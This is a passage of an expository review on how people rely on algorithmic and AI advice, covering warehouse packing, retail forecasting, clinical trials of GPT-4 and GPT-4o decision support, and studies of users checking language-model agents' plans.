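Warehouse packers can change the plan they are given. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm designed to minimize empty space selects the box for each order and the arrangement of items in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time.

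Sun and colleagues divide the departures into two kinds. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm does not and finds a better solution. She might notice, for example, that a coat folds flat enough for a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, she can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly because it is hard to fit everything into the prescribed box, so she takes a bigger one. According to slides by Imdahl that summarise the study, about three-quarters of the box changes were to a larger size.

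To allow for this behaviour, the researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. They compared the new algorithm with the original in a two-week randomised experiment in 2018, involving 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues' summary. Among the packages the model had picked out, workers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the original, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

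Workers switch boxes less often partly because someone told to use a large box has less reason to look for a larger one, so the time saved is better evidence of a benefit. However, some workers would have managed with the smaller box and now use more cardboard. Miller (2020), in the university news article *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving for Alibaba at more than $2.6 million a year.

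Amazon, by contrast, is reportedly trying to make its warehouse managers follow the software's plan. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter item, describes managers bypassing software that tells them how to deploy their staff. Some complained that it recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages, or moved people away from urgent work. The item also quotes an Amazon planning document that describes enforcement as "our highest-leverage mechanism." The complaints are second-hand, and the item doesn't measure whether the managers' plans were better. If the managers are right about even some of these cases, enforcement would prevent them from correcting the software's mistakes, just as forbidding overrides would for judges.

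An override can also serve a goal that the software leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket managers moved automated orders from busy days to quieter ones, which spread out the work of unpacking deliveries, something the software did not consider. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about a field experiment, describes store managers who delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. The speaker's abstract treats these departures as possible signs of bias, but judging them by stock levels alone could miss a good reason like the one in the supermarkets.

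### Naive advice weighting

A planner may have useful knowledge and still use it poorly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to use naive advice weighting, which means taking a weighted average of their own figure and the software's. It is naive because the weight stays roughly the same whether or not the person has private information, meaning knowledge relevant to the forecast that the software lacks.

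Suppose a planner always averages her own figure with the software's, and the software recommends ordering 100 units. One week, she knows about a local festival that makes 160 the right order. Another week, she knows nothing special but feels that 130 is about right, when the correct order is 100.

| What the planner knows | Software's figure | Her own figure | Her order | Right order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
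| A festival is coming | 100 | 160 | 130 | 160 | 30 too few |
| Nothing special | 100 | 130 | 115 | 100 | 15 too many |

She relies on the software too much in the festival week, when she has good evidence that its figure is wrong, and too little in the ordinary week. The same habit causes both errors. Someone who looked only at the average weight she gives the software would conclude that she trusts it a reasonable amount.

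No fixed weight solves the problem. Let w be the weight on the software's figure, let v be the change in demand that only the planner knows about, and let σ be the typical size of the random error in her own figure. If the software is right about everything except v, the average squared error of her order is

w²v² + (1 − w)²σ².

The first term comes from ignoring what she knows, and the second from letting her random errors into the order. The total is smallest when w = σ²/(v² + σ²). With σ = 30, the best weight on the software is 1 in an ordinary week, when v = 0, and 0.2 in a festival week, when v = 60. If one week in ten has a festival, the best fixed weight is about 0.71, which leaves a typical error of 16 units. A planner who used the best weight for each week would have a typical error of about 8.5 units.

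Averaging is sensible when two forecasters are about equally good and make unrelated errors, because the errors partly cancel out. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that an even mix of a statistical model and a manager's judgement predicted better than either did alone. But habitual averaging leads to worse plans when the planner's own figure is much more useful for some decisions than for others, as it is when she only sometimes knows about a festival.

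Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for the habit in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants which factors the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This helped participants judge when to depart from its predictions and reduced their error by 25%.

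In a third experiment, researchers encouraged participants not to average but to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only to account for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. In the example, the planner would estimate how many extra units the festival will sell. She would add 60 to the software's figure in the festival week and nothing in the ordinary week, and would be right both times.

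In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) had already proposed asking people for this adjustment instead of a full forecast, so that an algorithm could use the answer. They argued that a person making a full forecast has to weigh last year's sales, the season and the price as well as the festival, and may make a random error with each. The software has already accounted for everything except the festival, so asking only about the festival keeps the other errors out. The benefit is greater when people are less consistent in how they use the information the software already has.

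The procedure only works if the planner knows what the software has left out, and in a company she often doesn't. If the festival takes place every year, the software's forecast may already account for it through last year's sales, and adding 60 units would count the festival twice. This is one reason why simply listing the algorithm's inputs helped participants. But the online participants were not professional planners, and the experimenters gave them clear private information about products they had no stake in. A real planner's private information may be a rumour from a salesperson who wants more stock.

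*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically when an AI system's advice helps a person who combines it imperfectly with what she already knows. One such imperfection is correlation neglect, or treating the advice as independent of one's own information when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units a week and sold 160 last week, and the normal level deserves twice as much weight as last week's figure. The best forecast is then (100 + 100 + 160)/3 = 120. The planner and the software both arrive at 120 from the same sales report. If she treats the software's figure as fresh evidence of rising demand, she in effect counts last week twice and forecasts (100 + 100 + 160 + 160)/4 = 130. She would have stayed at 120 if she had just averaged the two forecasts, so averaging, a habit that wastes private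 information, can protect against this error.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A manager who keeps rejecting good recommendations may seem to dislike taking advice from a computer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In several of their experiments, participants forecast how well students would do in business school. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Participants then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

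*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite. Participants made an estimate, such as how popular a song would be, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between it and their first estimate. Someone who moves from 130 to 115 after receiving advice of 100 has given it a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Other researchers who were asked to guess the result had predicted the reverse.

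Both findings can be true because the experiments differed. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and in most of the experiments they compared it with another person's advice. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. However, Logg and colleagues describe earlier work by Dijkstra (1999) in which participants still favoured an expert system's advice after seeing it err.

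People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it too little. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.45 to an algorithm's advice and 0.30 to the same advice from a person, when the best weight would be 0.8. She under-relies on the algorithm even though she shows algorithm appreciation by Logg and colleagues' measure.

Retail planners work under most of the conditions that weaken people's preference for algorithmic advice. They are experienced, they are usually choosing between the software's figure and their own, and they see its forecasts fail every week. The managers at Zara and the car-parts merchants did override the software too much, as one might expect under these conditions. But neither study compared software with a human adviser, so they might have resisted a consultant's advice just as firmly. Aversion to algorithms also can't explain why the Zara managers accepted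 more prices when stock was running out, since every price came from the same software.

A desire for some control may also matter. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly, and that allowing larger changes made little difference. This is a reason for retailers to allow small overrides, even if many are useless, provided planners then leave the rest of the recommendation alone.

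In a study of fact-checking with AI, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Too little confidence in the AI played a smaller part. If retail planners are similar, showing them how often their own overrides were wrong may change their behaviour more than showing them evidence that the software is accurate.

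## Doctors making treatment plans with a language model

After diagnosing a patient, a doctor usually has to plan several steps, deciding which tests to order, which treatment to start and when to see the patient again. Researchers call this management reasoning. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, it also includes the patient's preferences, the limits of the health system and decisions to watch and wait.

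Patients with the same condition can need different plans. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient's lung. The doctors might do a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or schedule one for later if the health system can reliably arrange it. A patient who wants to avoid an invasive procedure might have another kind of scan instead.

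An aid can therefore give a doctor a wrong belief about the patient, or a wrong plan for a patient whose condition the doctor has understood. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes examples of both from older software. In one study, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. Those drugs might have suited a patient who had the condition. In another study, wrong alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors, so the software made the plans themselves worse. On Swarup's list, a wrong diagnosis is closer to damaged beliefs (A5) than to damaged planning (A2). Many trials of language models test only diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about planning.

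### Five cases with no single right answer

Goh and colleagues directly tested how doctors manage patients, in a randomised trial with 92 American doctors. About three-quarters were fully qualified and the rest were still in specialist training. All could use their normal reference works and search the internet, and half could also use OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 through ChatGPT. They had an hour to work through up to five written cases based on real patients. The doctors received each case's information in stages and could not change earlier answers.

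For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers and the points each would earn. In one case, a 72-year-old developed atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery. The 23 points covered the first tests, the decision about blood thinners and the monitoring after discharge. One strong answer earned 21 points and one weak answer earned 8. The lists were meant to be as thorough as possible, so a score of 40% was not a failing mark.

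Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%. After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, the estimated difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for time reduced the difference to 5.4 points, and adjusting for length reduced it to 3.7.

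The scoring had no penalty for wrong answers. A doctor who copied one good and one bad suggestion from GPT-4 would score the same as one who copied only the good suggestion, so the main result could not reveal automation bias. A single reviewer, who did not know which answers were written with GPT-4, also rated them for possible harm. He rated 4.2% of the answers written with GPT-4 as highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of the others. For a medium likelihood of harm, the figures were 8.5% and 11.4%. These ratings give little sign that GPT-4 made the plans more or less dangerous, though one reviewer's judgement is weak evidence.

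### How much good advice went unused

Goh and colleagues also gave the five cases to GPT-4 alone, five times each. The table compares the results with those of their earlier 50-doctor trial of diagnosis, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024).

| Trial | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
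| Management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In the diagnosis trial, the doctors benefited little from a model that did much better than they did. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, which would be selective adherence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

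Doctors using GPT-4 scored about as well on management as GPT-4 alone, but they may not have used all its good advice, because they also had good ideas of their own. If their ideas overlapped with GPT-4's only by chance, a doctor who wrote down every good idea from both would score about 64% (0.357 + 0.437 − 0.357 × 0.437). The overlap was probably larger, and the one-hour limit and the cap on points for each question would also lower the achievable score. Even so, doctors who added anything to GPT-4's answers should have beaten it, unless they left out some of its good ideas.

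The doctors may never have seen some of that advice, so we can't assume they rejected it. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had only basic training and wrote their own prompts. The comparison is also imprecise, because the confidence interval runs from the doctors scoring nine points below GPT-4 to seven points above it.

In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 gained more on the diagnostic questions (12.1 points) than on the management questions (6.1 points), so the two trials don't show that GPT-4 helps doctors with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, suggests that the trials' results may have differed because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the model. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and if a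 newer model's advice is better, ignoring that advice could do more harm.

### When researchers plant mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately put mistakes into the model's recommendations to find out what doctors do with bad advice. They scored diagnostic reasoning (the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps) but not treatment.

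The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were supposed to be subtle and clinically significant, but a trained doctor could identify them. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

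Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with the errors.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias, but no group worked without the model. Doctors who receive a bad recommendation miss the help a good one would have given, even if they reject the bad one. Suppose that doctors working alone would be right 60% of the time, and that they follow 70% of good recommendations and no bad ones. By the formula from the first section, they would be right in 88% of cases with good recommendations and 60% of cases with bad ones. They would average 74% over three cases of each kind. The 88% and 74% are close to the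 trial's 90.5% and 76.1%, even though the doctors in this example never followed a bad recommendation.

If the doctors would have been right 80% of the time alone, and did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, the trial's results imply that they followed about a quarter of the bad recommendations. The trial shows that errors in the advice lead to worse diagnoses, but how much of the harm came from automation bias depends on how accurate the doctors would have been without the advice.

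An experiment with a no-AI baseline gives clearer evidence of harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made them much less accurate than they were with no recommendations. The review also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

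Planting errors in half the cases may also make doctors more suspicious than they would be at work. They would have less reason to expect a mistake from a model that was wrong in one case out of twelve. The high error rate can also distort the result in the other direction, because averaging over all the cases exaggerates the harm the model's mistakes would do in a clinic where they are rarer.

### Does training or experience protect doctors?

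All of Qazi and colleagues' participants had taken the AI course, so the results can't show whether training reduced the harm from bad advice. They do suggest that training didn't fully protect doctors from it. A trial could test whether training helps by randomly assigning doctors to take the course or not, then giving some doctors in each group recommendations with errors.

Other trials of trained doctors have the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes one with 60 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Doctors who also saw ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to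 be scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors evidently still had room to improve after training, even with a newer model. But the ratings came from three other language models and gave doctors extra information, so the gain doesn't show that the doctors could have found the errors unaided.

The evidence that experience helps is somewhat better. The medical education review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. They may not know the condition well enough to have a plan of their own to compare with the recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which doctors resisted wrong explanations better than laypeople. But the doctors deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming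 their own judgement.

Experience in diagnosis may not protect a doctor as well against bad advice when she plans treatment. She can reject a wrong diagnosis by looking for a symptom that doesn't fit, but to reject a poor plan she may have to know that the local laboratory is slow or that the patient can't afford to return. A specialist new to the clinic could miss both. None of these trials tested this possibility, because all of them used deliberate errors in diagnostic advice.

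### Care plans in two Nigerian clinics

Health workers who wrote care plans for real patients followed a language model's advice almost regardless of whether it was good. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. Each worker examined a patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual care, so the health worker's plans did not affect the patient.

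The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that moved their plans closer to the doctor's. By the formula from the first section, choosing at random can't produce better plans than the better planner would make alone.

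The health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of their plans and overwhelmingly reported that the feedback was helpful. The doctors who had seen the patients compared the two versions of each plan without knowing which was which, and found little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the model led workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The workers did not find significantly more cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia.

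Three academic doctors who read a sample of the plans without seeing the patients preferred the revised versions. Like the model, they could tell whether a plan fit the written notes, but not whether the health worker had missed a symptom or failed to write it down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the clinic's doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

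This is a reason to be cautious about Goh and colleagues' management scores, which also came from experts reading written answers. The Kano doctors were comparing the plans with their own, and they could have been wrong too. But the laboratory results don't depend on the doctors' opinions, and they show no consistent improvement. The health workers had less training than Goh's doctors and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. So clinicians with more training might have chosen better among the recommendations.

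### Better plans on paper in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the largest of these trials, which measured patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, provided the care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes, according to Michigan Public (2026).

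Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits judged that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). But patients did not do significantly better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

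The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since treatment seldom failed in either group. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. The researchers found no significant difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or prescribed malaria drugs to people who didn't need them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, reported 13% fewer treatment errors, but its reviewers also judged care from the records.

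The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool issued when it found something in the notes that might be wrong or harmful. They rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, and another 424 as mostly so. Officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, so they did not fully follow at least 299 of the alerts rated definitely safe and appropriate. The experts considered officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. This looks like widespread under-reliance, although some officers may have known something about the patient that was missing from the notes.

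Clinicians at the same clinics had also accepted harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from GPT-4o. This was not a randomised trial. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of them and partly adopted 42. Clinicians used the feedback to reduce a risk in their original notes in only 118 records, about a fifth of the records where reviewers had found such a risk.

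Clinicians seem more receptive to bad advice than to good in these figures, but the comparison may not be fair. About a third of the harmful responses left out an important possible diagnosis. If the clinician hadn't thought of it either, her final notes would omit it even if she had ignored the model. A harmful recommendation may also match what she had already planned. To separate these cases from automation bias, researchers would have to check whether each mistake was already in the notes before the model commented. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful recommendations had injured a patient.

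### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already chosen which facts to include. Doctors in a clinic have to find those facts by questioning and examining the patient, and may stop looking when a recommendation seems to settle the matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly distinguishes fixed written cases from a consultation in which the doctor is still gathering information when the AI makes its suggestions. Goh and colleagues' staged cases reproduced some of this process, but their doctors could not choose what to ask next.

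Doctors may also have less time in a clinic than in a study. Goh's participants averaged about 13 minutes per written case with GPT-4, without a patient to examine. In the Kenyan trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. An officer who must fit the examination, the notes and an alert into that time may dismiss the alert without reading it properly, or accept it to save time.

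The patient can correct a plan too. A doctor might follow a recommendation to prescribe tablets three times a day, then learn that the patient works nights and won't manage that schedule. A written case can mention such a problem, but then the doctor doesn't have to discover it. A good plan can also fail because the patient doesn't take the drugs or doesn't come back, and a score for the written plan would not measure that.

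Colleagues provide another check. Michigan Public describes a Kenyan clinician named Njeri who said she would have sent a sick child home if AI Consult had not prompted her to look again. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If the tool had been wrong, the specialist might have caught the error before the child received any drugs. But a colleague who assumes the software has already checked a plan may check it less carefully.

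Follow-up can also reveal a mistake. A doctor who isn't sure about a diagnosis can start a treatment, ask the patient to return in three days, and change the treatment if there is no improvement. Such a plan is partial in Bratman's sense because it leaves some decisions for later, and it can still work after a wrong recommendation that would make a plan without follow-up fail. The doctors in Goh's study could include follow-up in their plans, but they couldn't learn how their patients responded.

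Fourteen days may be enough to see whether an infection clears, but not whether someone with high blood pressure should have started treatment. Among Kenyan patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17.4% started treatment when the officer had AI Consult and 23.5% when the officer did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and any harm from delaying treatment would probably appear only after the trial had ended.

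## People checking the plans of a language model agent

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by booking a flight or paying a bill. A doctor who accepts bad advice from ChatGPT still has to write the prescription herself, which gives her another chance to notice the mistake. An agent both writes the plan and carries it out, so a user who approves a bad plan may not think about it again until the agent has spent the money.

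*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. Its 248 participants, recruited through the paid research website Prolific, worked through six everyday errands with an agent: two currency trades, a credit card payment, a television repair, a set of alarms, a return flight and a week's trip to Japan. For each errand, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment or a flight search. Everything ran in a simulation, with no real money.

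### Editing the plan and supervising the actions

He and colleagues varied two things separately. Some participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, while others had to leave it as it was. Some also supervised the agent as it worked, approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action themselves. The others simply received the result. This produced four groups of similar size:

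| | Agent acted alone | Participant supervised each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed | 63 people | 64 people |
| Plan editable | 61 people | 60 people |

The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5:

- 1: It leaves out part of what the user asked for.
- 2: It covers the request but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions into one main step.
- 3: It covers the request, but at least one step doesn't match the action needed.
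- 4: It covers the request, but some details are missing or wrong.
- 5: It covers the request and includes all the necessary details.

Participants also said, yes or no, whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. Three of the agent's six plans scored 5 and three were flawed, so participants would have calibrated trust half the time, on average, if they trusted every plan, trusted none, or tossed a coin. Their actual average was 0.50.

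### Trust that hardly tracked quality

The clearest evidence comes from the two groups that could not edit, because everyone in them judged the same plans. Between 79% and 97% of these participants trusted each of the three flawed plans, and between 81% and 97% trusted each of the three correct ones. Averaged over the plans and both groups, trust was 87% for both flawed and correct plans, so *a* and *b* would be equal in the formula from the first section.

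| Errand | Plan score | Trusted the plan (range over the two groups) | Correct result when the agent did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The currency plan had the most damaging flaw. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In shortened form, the agent's plan was:

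1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
   - Buy euros.
   - Sell US dollars.

The plan includes both trades in a sensible order, with the right amounts in the full version. But the agent performs only one action per main step, so it bought the euros, moved on from step 2 and never sold the dollars. To prevent this, a user had to split step 2 into two main steps.

To find this error, the user had to think about how the agent would carry out the plan. Comparing the plan with the request was not enough, since the plan mentions everything the user asked for. He and colleagues had explained the format to participants in a tutorial, but such a rule is easy to forget when reading a plan that makes sense in ordinary English. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", much as some pilots had settled for the computer's route to San Antonio.

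The scores are an imperfect guide to which plans deserved trust. Participants had to say whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome. The credit card plan was flawed because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number. The agent could not complete the task without this step, according to He and colleagues, yet they report a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The Japan plan scored 5, but the agent nearly always carried it out incorrectly because it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The researchers would have marked a participant wrong on both plans for trusting the credit card plan and distrusting the Japan plan, even though those judgments matched the usual outcomes.

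The participants' trust was not much more accurate when judged by outcomes instead. Depending on the errand, 79% to 94% of the people in the fully automatic group trusted the plan, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The errand with the lowest success rate received more trust than the one with the highest.

The three errands with flawed plans were also the ones that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. This probably doesn't explain the result, because people tended to trust a plan less when they thought the errand was risky. The risk should have made them more suspicious of the flawed plans.

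### How editing spoiled good plans

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Editing raised the average score on the currency trades from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. If everyone who split the step correctly scored 5 and everyone else stayed at 2, about one participant in nine found the error. The execution results fit this estimate, since the agent completed both trades for 10% to 13% of the people who could edit and for none of those who couldn't.

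Editing did not improve either of the other flawed plans. The credit card plan stayed at about 3, and the repair plan fell from 3.0 to between 2.7 and 2.9. To fix the repair plan, participants only had to delete its last step, an unnecessary one to notify the user. That step matched none of the agent's available actions and could lead the agent to request the same repair twice.

Participants introduced mistakes into the correct plans, lowering their scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the errand and the group. The alarm plan worsened most. When participants could not edit it, the agent set the right alarms in 95% of cases when acting alone and 89% when supervised by the participant. When participants could edit it, those rates were 75% and 82%.

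He and colleagues don't report which edits made the plans worse. Participants used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have removed details that looked redundant but that the agent needed. They may also have felt they should change something, since the experimenters had given them editing tools and taught them how to use them. Users at home wouldn't have a researcher's expectations to consider, so they might leave more plans alone and do less harm.

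Most participants edited something, but few found the missing trade, and some broke plans that needed no change. The same group over-relied and under-relied on the agent within about half an hour.

### What supervision added

The agent often failed even with a good plan. It completed the errand correctly about two-thirds of the time when the plan scored 5, 59% of the time when the plan scored 3 or 4, and 1.8% of the time when the plan scored 1 or 2. Nearly all the failures with good plans happened because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

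Supervising the actions could catch such failures. On the trip to Japan, supervision raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%. Still, more than three-quarters of the people who supervised that trip got a wrong result, although they could see the request and could have chosen the matching itinerary. Supervision did not help with the currency trades if the plan was fixed, because a participant who noticed that the agent had skipped the second trade could not add a step at that stage.

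Across all six errands, the agent produced correct results 54% of the time when it worked alone, 56% when people both edited and supervised, 53% when they only supervised, and 47% when they only edited. These overall differences were not significant, because gains on some errands offset losses on others.

Editing plans increased participants' mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, and supervising the agent's actions increased their effort. Participants who edited plans were also less confident in them, and those who supervised were less confident in how the agent carried them out. The added doubt might have been useful if it had been about the plans that were wrong, but neither editing nor supervising improved calibrated trust.

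Current agents might avoid these particular mistakes. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared, and putting two trades into one step is partly a problem of the software around the model. The stakes were also small. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result, or at most £0.60 across all six errands. Someone checking a transfer from her own savings would probably look harder, but she might also be less suspicious than a participant who had seen an obvious failure a few minutes earlier.

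Nobody in the experiment did the errands without an agent, so the experiment can't show whether using the agent led to worse plans than people would have made themselves.

### How often to check

Users could check every step, only the final result, or something in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, read through the history from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent what to fix and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

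Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose each step has a small chance ε of going wrong, the user checks every k steps, and each check takes c seconds. If there is an error, it will lie about halfway through the block on average. The user then has to inspect about k/2 steps to find it, at d seconds each, and the agent has to redo about k/2 steps, at r seconds each. A block contains an error with probability of roughly εk, so the time spent on checks and repairs, per step of the task, is about

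c/k + εk(d + r)/2.

Checking more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when k = √(2c/(ε(d + r))). For example, if a check takes 15 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10 seconds and redoing one takes 20 seconds, the best gap between checks is 1/√ε steps. With one error in every 100 steps, the user should check every 10 steps and will find an error at about one check in ten. With one error in every 10,000 steps, she should check every 100 steps and will find an error at about one check in a hundred.

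Zhou and colleagues' full model allows each step to have its own error rate and costs. They tested its schedule of checks with 48 people, using simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking video game. Compared with checking only at the end, checking at the scheduled points cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

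The researchers set the agents' accuracy so low that an agent would finish a task without a mistake only about a third of the time, but six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. With a more reliable agent, intermediate checks would save less time, and participants would have less reason to take each one seriously. The researchers also assumed in their model that a person asked to check will notice any error.

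In three runs of the cooking game that Zhou and colleagues watched, people saw that the result was wrong but could not identify the first error. They had watched the agent carry on after its mistake and expected it to correct itself later. When an agent sometimes corrects its own mistakes, its users have a reason to overlook later ones.

### Checking the wrong thing

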